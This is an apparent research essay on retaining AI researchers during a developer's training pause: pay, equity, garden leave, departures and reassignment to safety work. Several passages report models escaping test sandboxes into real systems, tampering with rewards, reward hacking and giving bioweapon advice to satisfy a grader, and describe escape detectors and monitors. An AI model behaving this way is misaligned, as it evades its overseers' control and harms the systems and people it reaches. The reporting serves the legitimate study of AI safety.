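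The figures for noncompetes understate their effect on people who have signed one. Nearly half of 1,029 members of a professional association for engineers told Marx that an employer had asked them to sign. If half of Michigan's inventors had noncompetes and only they reacted, an average fall of 8.1% in job changes would mean a fall of about 16% for those who had signed. The true fall for that group is probably smaller, since people without noncompetes seem to change jobs less too. Even so, the gap between the two tools is narrower than it appears in the table.

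Noncompetes and unvested equity also differ in how long they last. A noncompete doesn't run down while a person stays in the job, and the engineers in Marx's survey were typically bound for one or two years after leaving. Unvested equity shrinks each month unless the company grants more, and it stops restraining people on the day they resign. Louis Rabaut, a Michigan employment lawyer, rated the enforceability of noncompetes there at 1 out of 10 before the repeal, 8 just after it, and between 4 and 6 later, as judges grew tired of the clauses. He also recalled that employers became less keen on noncompetes once they noticed that the clauses made it harder to hire.

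These studies don't measure the effect of garden leave separately. The Michigan and Hawaii results are the closest evidence. Because garden leave is paid, people should be more willing to accept the wait, though perhaps also more willing to resign.

### When rivals can replace the money

The studies of unvested equity average over people whose new employers replaced all, some or none of the equity they gave up. Most employers are unlikely to spend millions of dollars on a single recruit below the top ranks, but an AI developer that has already decided to pay a researcher $5 million a year may be willing to add $4.5 million in stock to replace what the researcher forfeits. In that case, the large effect seen among chief executives could mostly disappear.

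A rival's money is less effective against a noncompete. When Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006, he didn't contest his noncompete and agreed not to become a Google employee for a year. Marx and Fleming use him as an example of someone who could afford to wait. A rival can pay a researcher to sit out a noncompete or garden leave, but it doesn't get the researcher's work until the period ends. This is the protection a pausing company would value most against a rich competitor, but California doesn't allow it.

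Wealth also weakens both tools. A researcher who has already sold millions of dollars of vested shares can live without the next instalment, and can take an unpaid year off if a contract requires it. The evidence on chief executives suggests that well-paid people still care about unvested equity, but those executives were mostly choosing between good jobs, while a researcher in a pause would be deciding whether to give up research they had spent years preparing to do.

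Averages are a poor guide to a group this small. If 400 researchers left at the same rate as Hawaii's tech workers before the noncompete ban, about 36 would leave each quarter, and an 11% change would be about four people. A company could keep those four and still lose its lead if one exceptional researcher took six colleagues to a competitor. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns about this kind of group departure, which none of these estimates measures separately.

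No study in either group looked at a company that had deliberately stopped its main work, which is a serious gap, especially for equity. Options for ordinary staff usually become more valuable when the stock market is strong, which also tends to be when other firms are hiring, so they retain people best when the risk of losing them is greatest. *The Option to Quit* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) presents this as one of their advantages. A pause by a single company would break this link, because its shares could fall while its rivals were doing well and recruiting hard. In a joint pause the link would probably hold, and equity would work more as it did in the studies.

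## What AI companies have paid to keep researchers, and who left anyway

None of those studies followed AI researchers. Since 2025, AI companies have tried large bonuses, faster vesting, counteroffers and garden leave on the same people a paused developer would want to keep. They did so during a boom, when their shares were gaining value and nobody's research had stopped. A payment that failed to keep someone then would probably be even less effective if one company paused alone.

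### Meta's offers and OpenAI's answer

In mid-2025 Meta began staffing a new "superintelligence" group largely with people from other labs. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) puts Meta's reported packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and, at the extreme, in the billions.

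The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over several years, though Meta disputed that description. He joined Meta a few months later, so a paused company can't assume that a researcher who has refused a rival once will keep refusing.

OpenAI lost several researchers to Meta in the summer of 2025. That August, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving one-time awards to about 1,000 technical staff, roughly a third of its workforce. The awards ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, and OpenAI would pay them quarterly over two years.

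A $2 million award pays $250,000 a quarter, so the amount someone would lose by leaving falls from $2 million at the start to $1 million after a year. A rival that can offer a star researcher $5 million a year can easily cover either sum. The award was better suited to keeping the many engineers who might get an outside offer a little above their current pay. About half the money was still unpaid when OpenAI held its partial pause in August 2026. No published figures compare departures among people who did and didn't receive the award, so its effect is unknown.

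OpenAI's ordinary stock pay averaged $1.5 million a person in 2025 across about 4,000 employees, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That was about six times Google's inflation-adjusted average around the time it went public, and total stock pay equaled 46% of OpenAI's revenue. The average covers all kinds of jobs, so leading researchers presumably received much more.

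The researcher in the earlier invented example, with $3 million vesting each year, therefore earned twice OpenAI's average in stock. If a pause cut OpenAI's share price by 40%, restoring everyone's stock pay to its 2025 level would cost about $2.4 billion a year.

Anthropic's staff costs passed $100,000 per person per month in 2026, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). The deferred bonus in the earlier example was also $100,000 a month, so paying such a bonus to everyone at Anthropic would roughly double the company's staff costs. This is a strong argument for limiting it to the people whose departure would do the most damage.

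### Dropping the vesting cliff

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025 and removed it that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the company wanted new staff to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before their first shares vested. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer.

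The change makes a job offer more attractive because a candidate no longer has to work for months before earning any equity. It may matter particularly at a company that might pause. Under a twelve-month cliff, a researcher who joined in January and lost the job to a pause in October would leave with no shares.

Removing the twelve-month vesting cliff also makes leaving cheaper. Suppose a new employee has a $6 million grant that vests evenly over four years, or $125,000 a month. With the cliff, an employee who resigns after eleven months loses the whole $6 million. Without it, the employee keeps the $1.375 million for months already worked and loses $4.625 million, so a rival that wants to replace everything the employee gives up has to pay $1.375 million less.

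AI developers grow fast, so more of their employees are in their first year than at a mature company. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022, according to Zeki Data, a British data company (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). At that rate, about half of these employees have been there for less than a year. They know less about the company's methods than its veterans do, but someone can learn a lot about training a frontier model in eight months.

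Rivals can also use faster vesting to recruit. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large grants that turn into cash within months. A researcher who leaves a paused company for such a grant profits from the move sooner. The new employer then has the same trouble keeping the researcher, who soon has less unvested equity to lose.

### Matching outside offers

An employer can wait until a rival makes an offer and then match it. In 2024 The Information reported that Meta had relaxed its long-standing practice of not raising pay for people who threatened to leave. Matching outside offers encourages other employees to seek them, as does reserving a bonus for people who have them.

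Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in 2025 that the company would not change its pay levels to counter Meta's offers to individual employees, because it would be unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally skilled colleague. According to Zeki, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left that year, while Meta hired three.

That comparison doesn't prove that refusing to match offers works better. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at well over $1 trillion when it listed in November 2026, so people with unvested shares had a strong reason to stay without a counteroffer. A pause could remove that reason and show that Anthropic's policy had depended on a rising valuation as well as on its staff's sense of fairness.

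Money didn't reliably keep the people Meta had recruited either. Several of its most prized hires left quickly, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Axios also reports that some researchers fear their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of the work of developing new models. This fear could make a pause harder, because a year at a company that has paused alone could look to them like a large part of their remaining high-earning career. A joint pause on capabilities research would ease the fear, because it would also delay the automation.

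### Garden leave at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the best-known garden leave in the industry. In April 2025 Business Insider, citing four former employees, reported that the company paid some departing staff in Britain not to join competitors for a set period. The restrictions commonly lasted six months, including for people who worked on its Gemini models, and a year for some senior researchers. DeepMind said it used them selectively. English courts will often enforce such restrictions, unlike Californian courts.

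The waiting period seems to have bothered people a good deal. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who was then a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote publicly in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. He was recruiting for a competitor, so he had a motive to advertise this, but the requests suggest that the restrictions did affect staff.

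The Financial Times reported in the same month that DeepMind had also introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The embargo is as long as the usual garden leave. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the company considered six months a useful head start, whether information got out through a paper or a departing researcher. Six months would cover the most sensitive part of a pause by one company, but little of a joint pause lasting years.

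Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment and retention worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. Researchers who want to build a reputation through papers may leave a company that won't let them publish. A paused developer would be tempted to restrict publication even further, and could lose some of the people whose knowledge it was trying to protect.

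### Who DeepMind hired and who it lost

In August 2026, Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Of those who left DeepMind during the preceding twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

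At least 60% of those who left joined one of three direct competitors. Garden leave evidently didn't stop many DeepMind staff from joining rivals, though it may have delayed those in Britain.

Slower hiring alone could explain the fall from twelve to two, even if departures didn't increase. A lab that hires 600 researchers in a year and loses 50 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it hires only 100 the next year and again loses 50, its ratio drops to 2 to 1.

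Zeki's growth figures give a rough idea of how much each factor matters. Growth equals hires minus departures, so

departures = growth ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

OpenAI's staff in these jobs grew by 97% a year, and the company made 5.7 hires per departure in 2025. That implies about 21 departures a year for every 100 people employed at the start of the year. Anthropic's growth of 152% and 22 hires per departure imply about 7. These estimates are crude, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the hiring ratios are for a single year. But they suggest that Anthropic lost a smaller share of its people, and that its much higher ratio was not simply a result of faster hiring.

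If DeepMind's staff had grown by a steady 27% a year, the same calculation would give an implausible rise in departures, from about 2 to 27 per 100 people. More likely, hiring slowed while departures rose. Zeki's regional figures fit that explanation, as DeepMind's share of hires for such jobs across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later.

Zeki also described a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models (ones that handle images or sound as well as text), because 19.2% of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of joiners. But with two joiners for each leaver, DeepMind would have gained specialists overall, hiring about 31 for every 19 it lost. The new specialists may not have had the same experience, which would matter to a company trying to restart after a pause.

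Better figures of this kind still could not isolate the effect of garden leave, because the data on where people went cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, while the reported restrictions applied in Britain. To measure the effect, a study would need to compare similar people in London and California, or people in London before and after the restriction entered their contracts. It would also need to count the people who turned down a job at DeepMind because of its contracts and those who never tried to leave because they didn't want to wait.

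Public career records can also be late and incomplete. Someone on garden leave may list DeepMind as their employer until the new job starts, so a move in the August 2026 data could reflect a decision made a year earlier. Zeki excluded managers and executives, who are among the people most likely to face a twelve-month wait. It may also have missed staff who publish little about themselves.

Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. Some long-serving researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to commercial products. Garden leave can make people wait before acting on these reasons, but it doesn't address any of them.

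### When a few people take others with them

In 2024, Google paid more than $2 billion for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer and part of his start-up's team. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. In the same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was moving to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

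Axios notes that one important hire can attract others and that one important departure can lead to more. This fits the forum essay's warning about senior researchers taking colleagues with them. It suggests that a company shouldn't value a retention bonus only by the recipient's own work. If keeping one researcher also keeps two close collaborators, the bonus may be worth paying even at three times the price.

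Some researchers leave to start companies. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing programs, had already founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. With that much money available, senior researchers at a paused company could start their own companies instead of joining an existing rival. A pause would have to account for these new developers even if it included every large one.

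Start-ups have trouble keeping people too. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left that summer, saying the role had affected her health and she wanted a more focused one. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

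Founders normally have more equity at stake than anyone else in a company, and these founders left anyway. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Cash or shares in an established company may have looked safer than a stake in a start-up that had released only one product. Unvested equity keeps people only to the extent that they expect it to be worth something. If a much larger developer paused alone, its staff could come to doubt the value of their equity too.

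The same source suggested that OpenAI also saw a chance to damage Murati's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. OpenAI's motives are unproven, but a rival of a paused company might reason the same way. Hiring a few well-known researchers in the first week of a pause would strengthen the rival's team and could persuade investors and remaining staff that the pause was failing. The rival might therefore pay those researchers more than their work alone was worth.

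Access to computing power may also have contributed to the departures. New labs struggle to get enough chips, while established ones have invested billions in data centres. A paused developer would have an advantage here, because it would still control huge clusters and halting its largest training runs would free part of them. Researchers told Axios that they care deeply about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to choose their own technical approach. A company could offer all three for safety work at little extra cost, provided the rules of the pause allowed experiments on that scale.

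### Selling shares before and after a listing

In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but more than a third of that went unused, presumably because many of those eligible expected the price to rise. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was planning a sale for its own staff at a valuation of at least $350 billion.

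A private company decides when such sales happen and who may take part, which gives it some influence over people who have already earned their shares. It loses most of that influence when it goes public. Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual while planning to let existing shareholders sell in the IPO, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

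Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that the final terms let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day. According to MarketWatch, four releases are due by early February, another 1.7 billion shares follow once the company publishes its results for 2026, and further releases come about every two weeks after each later earnings report. The early releases are subject to caps and other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

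These dates affect when people can afford to leave. If Anthropic paused in the week of the listing, most of its employees' wealth would still be in shares they couldn't sell. By late 2027, many could have enough cash to ignore a retention bonus or to spend several years doing unpaid research.

*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other shares and awards. Fore puts the total value of these holdings at about $232 billion at the offer price of $83, an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Cameron also cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, which would leave almost half with less.

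How well this wealth retains employees depends on how much of it is still unvested, which the $232 billion total doesn't show. If a quarter were unvested, the average employee would give up $11 million by resigning. That is far more than most retention bonuses, and few rivals would replace it for an ordinary engineer. But the employee would keep $33 million, enough to make the loss bearable for someone who badly wanted to continue capabilities research.

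### A share price that changes every day

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed that day at $97.17 and ended the next at $88.30. Fortune reported that they fell below the $83 offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. For an employee due to receive 10,000 shares over the next year, staying was worth $1.115 million at the opening price, less than $830,000 within a week, and about $1.2 million by 4 December.

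The price fell more than 25% from its opening level, and Anthropic had not stopped its research. A company that promised to protect its staff from a pause's effect on the share price would have trouble separating that effect from ordinary market swings. It could instead guarantee a cash value for the shares that vest during the pause, but then it might pay for losses the pause didn't cause.

A fall in Anthropic's share price would affect longer-serving and newer staff differently. Someone with an option to buy at $2.91 gains about $80 a share when the price is $83, and would still gain about $47 if the price fell by 40%, to $49.80, so older options are in little danger of becoming worthless. Someone with an option to buy at $83 would gain nothing unless the price rose back above that level, and might decide to join a rival rather than wait.

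Listing also makes it easier for a competitor to calculate a make-whole payment. Before, the competitor had to guess the value of private shares and persuade the researcher to accept the guess. Now both can look up the price, and a recruiter can wait until it falls to make an offer. Meanwhile, OpenAI can offer shares in a company that has yet to list, which Anthropic no longer can.

Staff who keep their shares out of loyalty or optimism may regret it. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Selling early is sensible for employees and not necessarily bad for their employer. Employees who have sold their vested shares depend less on the share price, so they have less to gain from ending a pause early, though they can also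 afford to resign.

Anthropic's registration statement describes a voting structure that would make it easier to pay for retention during a pause. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board, so outside investors would struggle to vote out directors who spent billions to keep researchers off capabilities work. Investors could still sell their shares, which would lower the value of everyone's equity. Employees other than the founders also receive a special class of stock, but it has votes only on limited matters and no financial rights, so it gives them no financial reason to stay.

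On the day of the listing, The Information published *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. Two weeks of trading was too short a time to tell, particularly since most of the shares were still locked up. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes tension between people who came for the company's mission and "IPO hopefuls". In a pause, those who came for the mission might find safety work more appealing than before, while the IPO hopefuls would compare the new share price with a rival's offer.

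Anthropic has tried to find out before hiring people whether they are coming mainly for the money. Its interviewers ask candidates what they would do if the company's stock fell to zero, according to Fore, in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. This is a good question for a company that may one day pause, but any candidate can guess the right answer and risks nothing by giving it while the shares are worth a fortune.

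## The training pauses of 2026 and the transfer of staff to safety work

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for safety reasons, and Anthropic postponed a much larger training run that autumn. These pauses were short, but they show how two leading developers used staff whose normal work had stopped or become less urgent.

### What the companies stopped

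In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives no start date for the pause. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused development over safety, and its other research and customer products continued.

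Researchers also lost access to tools immediately after the break-in, when OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided project by project what could resume. Many workloads were still waiting for stricter security in mid-August, so some researchers probably lost much more than two weeks.

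OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

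Anthropic paused some of its AI training in the summer of 2026, after finding that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, limited to higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks together with the software that runs and grades them. The company used the time to build an automated detector that blocks attempts to escape. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting a manual review or a better detector.

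In the autumn delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model, the main product of its research, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the company would wait longer if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Researchers who stayed on capabilities work therefore still had plenty to do.

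### Who moved, and for how long

Anthropic's first large transfer of staff began in April 2026, months before its summer pause. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

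Product engineers build applications and tools for customers. Most presumably know much less about training a frontier model than the researchers who do it, so a rival would learn less from hiring them. Their transfer shows that Anthropic could reorganise quickly, but it is weak evidence of whether capabilities researchers would accept a similar move. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning into safeguards and security work that spring, though Anthropic hasn't said how many.

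Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. Most did so by early summer, after perhaps two or three months. Unlike a retention bonus with a fixed date, this arrangement ends when the security work is finished. That gives staff a reason to declare the work finished too early, so someone with no stake in their return should judge whether they have met the criteria.

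Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments it used for reinforcement learning on its production models. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. The freeze lasted about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. This second group changed tasks but stayed within their speciality, which is probably the easiest kind of transfer for staff to accept.

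The transfer that Amodei described on 30 November is the most relevant to a long pause. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens from the same teams "for the indefinite future", according to Rojas. A rival would want these employees' knowledge. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the move of more than 100 employees as planned, so some of them may not have started their new work.

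A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, though a larger share of its researchers. Anthropic has moved groups of about this size at least twice in a year, which partly answers the earlier argument over whether a big company could switch much of its workforce to new tasks within weeks. It hasn't tried to move everyone who works on capabilities at once, as a full pause would require.

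OpenAI has disclosed less about its staff. Heath reported a shift of resources towards safety, but the company's August and September posts contain no figures for how many people moved. The August post does describe new duties. When automated monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A company that trains models around the clock needs many people who can interpret and respond to these alerts, and researchers who have run large training jobs are well suited to the work.

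### What makes a transfer workable

Moving staff to safety work is only useful if there is enough good work for them to do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He runs a company that has just reassigned its researchers, so he would want them to believe this. But the incidents of 2026 support his view, because they gave safety researchers real failures to explain.

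How well a researcher's skills transfer depends on the safety task. Reinforcement learning researchers already know how models exploit badly designed rewards, so they can look for the same flaws as a safety problem. Inference engineers can reduce the computing power needed for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used by the activity it monitors. Someone who has spent years choosing training data or designing model architectures may find security work less familiar. A leading researcher could become a beginner there, reporting to people who were formerly junior to them. That loss of standing is a good reason to move teams together with their leaders, and to give people with rare research skills a research question when the company doesn't need them to secure servers.

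Access to computing power can make up for some lost prestige. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments first, so a safety researcher might have been running experiments while a capabilities researcher waited. A company that pauses development could give large alignment experiments the same priority.

The chance to publish could also help retain researchers. Companies have an obvious reason to keep their best training methods secret, but Amodei wants other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them. Researchers who moved from capabilities to safety work might therefore be able to publish more. That would make them more attractive to other employers too, but a researcher who leaves to do alignment work at a rival harms the pause less than one who leaves to train the rival's next model, at least until the rival reassigns them.

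Whether transferred staff can return is harder to settle. Anthropic gave the people it moved in the spring a way to return, but the dozens it moved later have no return date. A definite return reassures people who see safety work as a temporary duty. But in a long pause, the company can't honestly promise that their old jobs will ever resume, and some of the safety work should become permanent anyway. It might do better to promise that people can choose among projects after a year and that time spent on safety will count fully towards promotion and new equity.

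### When safety work also improves the models

The main objection to redeployment is that a company can pause its training runs, move its researchers to safety work, and still develop better methods for building capable models. The company would keep its staff, but the pause would do less to slow progress in capabilities.

During its repairs in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training for problems including broken tasks, faulty configuration and reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. It readmitted the environments only after fixing them. A model trained on tasks that work, with graders that can't be fooled, should cheat less and learn more useful skills from the same amount of computing power.

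Repairing exploitable training environments improved safety. To see what would happen without such repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the simulated security tests.

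That experiment seems a better project for a pause than the repairs. It needed a cluster and people who know reinforcement learning well, but it produced a badly behaved model and an explanation of how the model got that way. Rivals could use the explanation to train safer models. It would help them much less in training stronger ones, although anyone who reads it also learns which environments to fix.

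Safety research has long overlapped with capabilities research. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 on human ratings, using a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Similar methods later helped turn language models into popular products.

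Judging safety work by benchmark scores makes the problem worse. Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A redeployed team told to improve such a score could do so by making the model more capable, perhaps without realising it.

Other safety work has much less effect on capabilities. The projects OpenAI and Anthropic describe vary a good deal, and the following judgements are rough.

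| Work | Staff whose skills fit | Likely help to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing training environments and graders | Reinforcement learning researchers | Large, once training resumes |
| Making monitoring cheaper | Inference engineers | Moderate, because the same methods can make models cheaper to run |
| Testing what models can do | Most researchers | Moderate, because tests reveal weaknesses to fix |
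| Training deliberately misaligned models to study them | Reinforcement learning researchers | Small |
| Isolating clusters and protecting model weights | Infrastructure and product engineers | Small, though it may allow larger runs to restart |

The overlap between safety and capabilities work makes a pause less effective, but not necessarily pointless. Suppose a company pauses for twelve months, and its safety work produces improvements that would have taken its capabilities team three months. After the restart, the company is nine months behind where it would have been and has a year's worth of safety work. If the improvements were worth eleven months, it would be only one month behind. An outsider would have trouble telling which had happened, particularly if the company kept the results secret.

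A rule about how the company may use the results would help more than a rule about which team does the work. It could let people repair environments during a pause but forbid training larger models on them until the pause ends. The company could also keep the most talented capabilities researchers on projects near the bottom of the table. But researchers may prefer the projects near the top, because those resemble their old jobs and keep them in practice for a restart. The company will be tempted to offer those projects to retain people, though it should refuse fairly often if it cares most about the pause.

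Continuing capabilities research weakens the 2026 pauses more than any overlap between safety and capabilities work does. Anthropic left most of its researchers in their existing roles, which is why Lifland expected the company's six-week pause to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### Who left, and what reassignment had to do with it

On the day OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several people who had recently left the company: Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year; Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios did not attribute these departures to the pause. They worked on safety and ethics, and a pause would normally help their projects.

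OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts about their pauses don't attribute any departure to a pause. But companies rarely volunteer why people leave, and someone who decided in August to leave might not have started a new job until the autumn.

A pause might even have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would leave without one, though he gave no figures. His argument is plausible for employees who thought the company was going too fast, and more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a letter in July asking for tools to pace development. A company that resumes early to please its capabilities researchers may therefore lose employees who wanted to slow down.

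OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that safety roles can fail to keep researchers. OpenAI set it up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike joined Anthropic at the end of the month. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups.

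Computing power was only part of the reason for those departures. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and his position afterwards was awkward regardless of what happened to the team. Leike's case is the clearer warning, because he complained specifically about resources and then moved to a direct competitor to do the same kind of work. A capabilities researcher reassigned to safety research would probably have less patience than Leike, who had chosen it.

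OpenAI's promise was weaker than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity the company had secured by mid-2023. If that capacity then grew fivefold, keeping the promise in full would have taken only 4% of the new total. A company that wants its redeployed researchers to trust it should promise them a number of chips or a share of its capacity at any given time, and publish what they receive each quarter.

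Senior people left OpenAI in early 2026 because it had moved resources from long-term research to improving ChatGPT, the Financial Times reported that February. One was Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, who said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. The company replied that long-term research remained central. Because these people lost open-ended research, their case is a reasonable comparison for how capabilities researchers might feel in a pause. However, they were asked to give it up for a product, and some people will accept a safety reason more readily than a commercial one.

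Google DeepMind also reassigned some of the researchers who developed AlphaFold before they moved to Anthropic in 2026. The new assignments may have weakened their attachment to the company, but Anthropic was also about to go public, and one prominent colleague's move made it easier for others to follow. Reassignment plausibly contributed to the departures in all of these cases, but it hasn't been shown to be the only cause of any of them. These examples also can't show how often reassignment goes badly, because they come from news coverage, and people who change jobs inside a company and stay for years don't make news.

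### From a few weeks to a year

Two weeks is too short to measure a change in resignations. By the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI loses about 21 of every 100 research and engineering staff a year. At that rate, a group of 400 would lose about three people in two weeks, and if a pause doubled the rate, it would lose three more. Nobody outside the company could distinguish that increase from chance, and most people need longer than two weeks to find another job and resign. If the doubled rate lasted a year, the group would lose 84 more people than usual, enough to threaten the restart.

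The summer pauses also came when staff had unusually good reasons to stay. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to list at valuations around a trillion dollars, so anyone with unvested shares stood to gain a lot by staying. Both companies also restricted training that summer, without a formal agreement, so a researcher annoyed by new rules at one would have found similar rules at the other. A company that paused alone for a year would not have either advantage for long.

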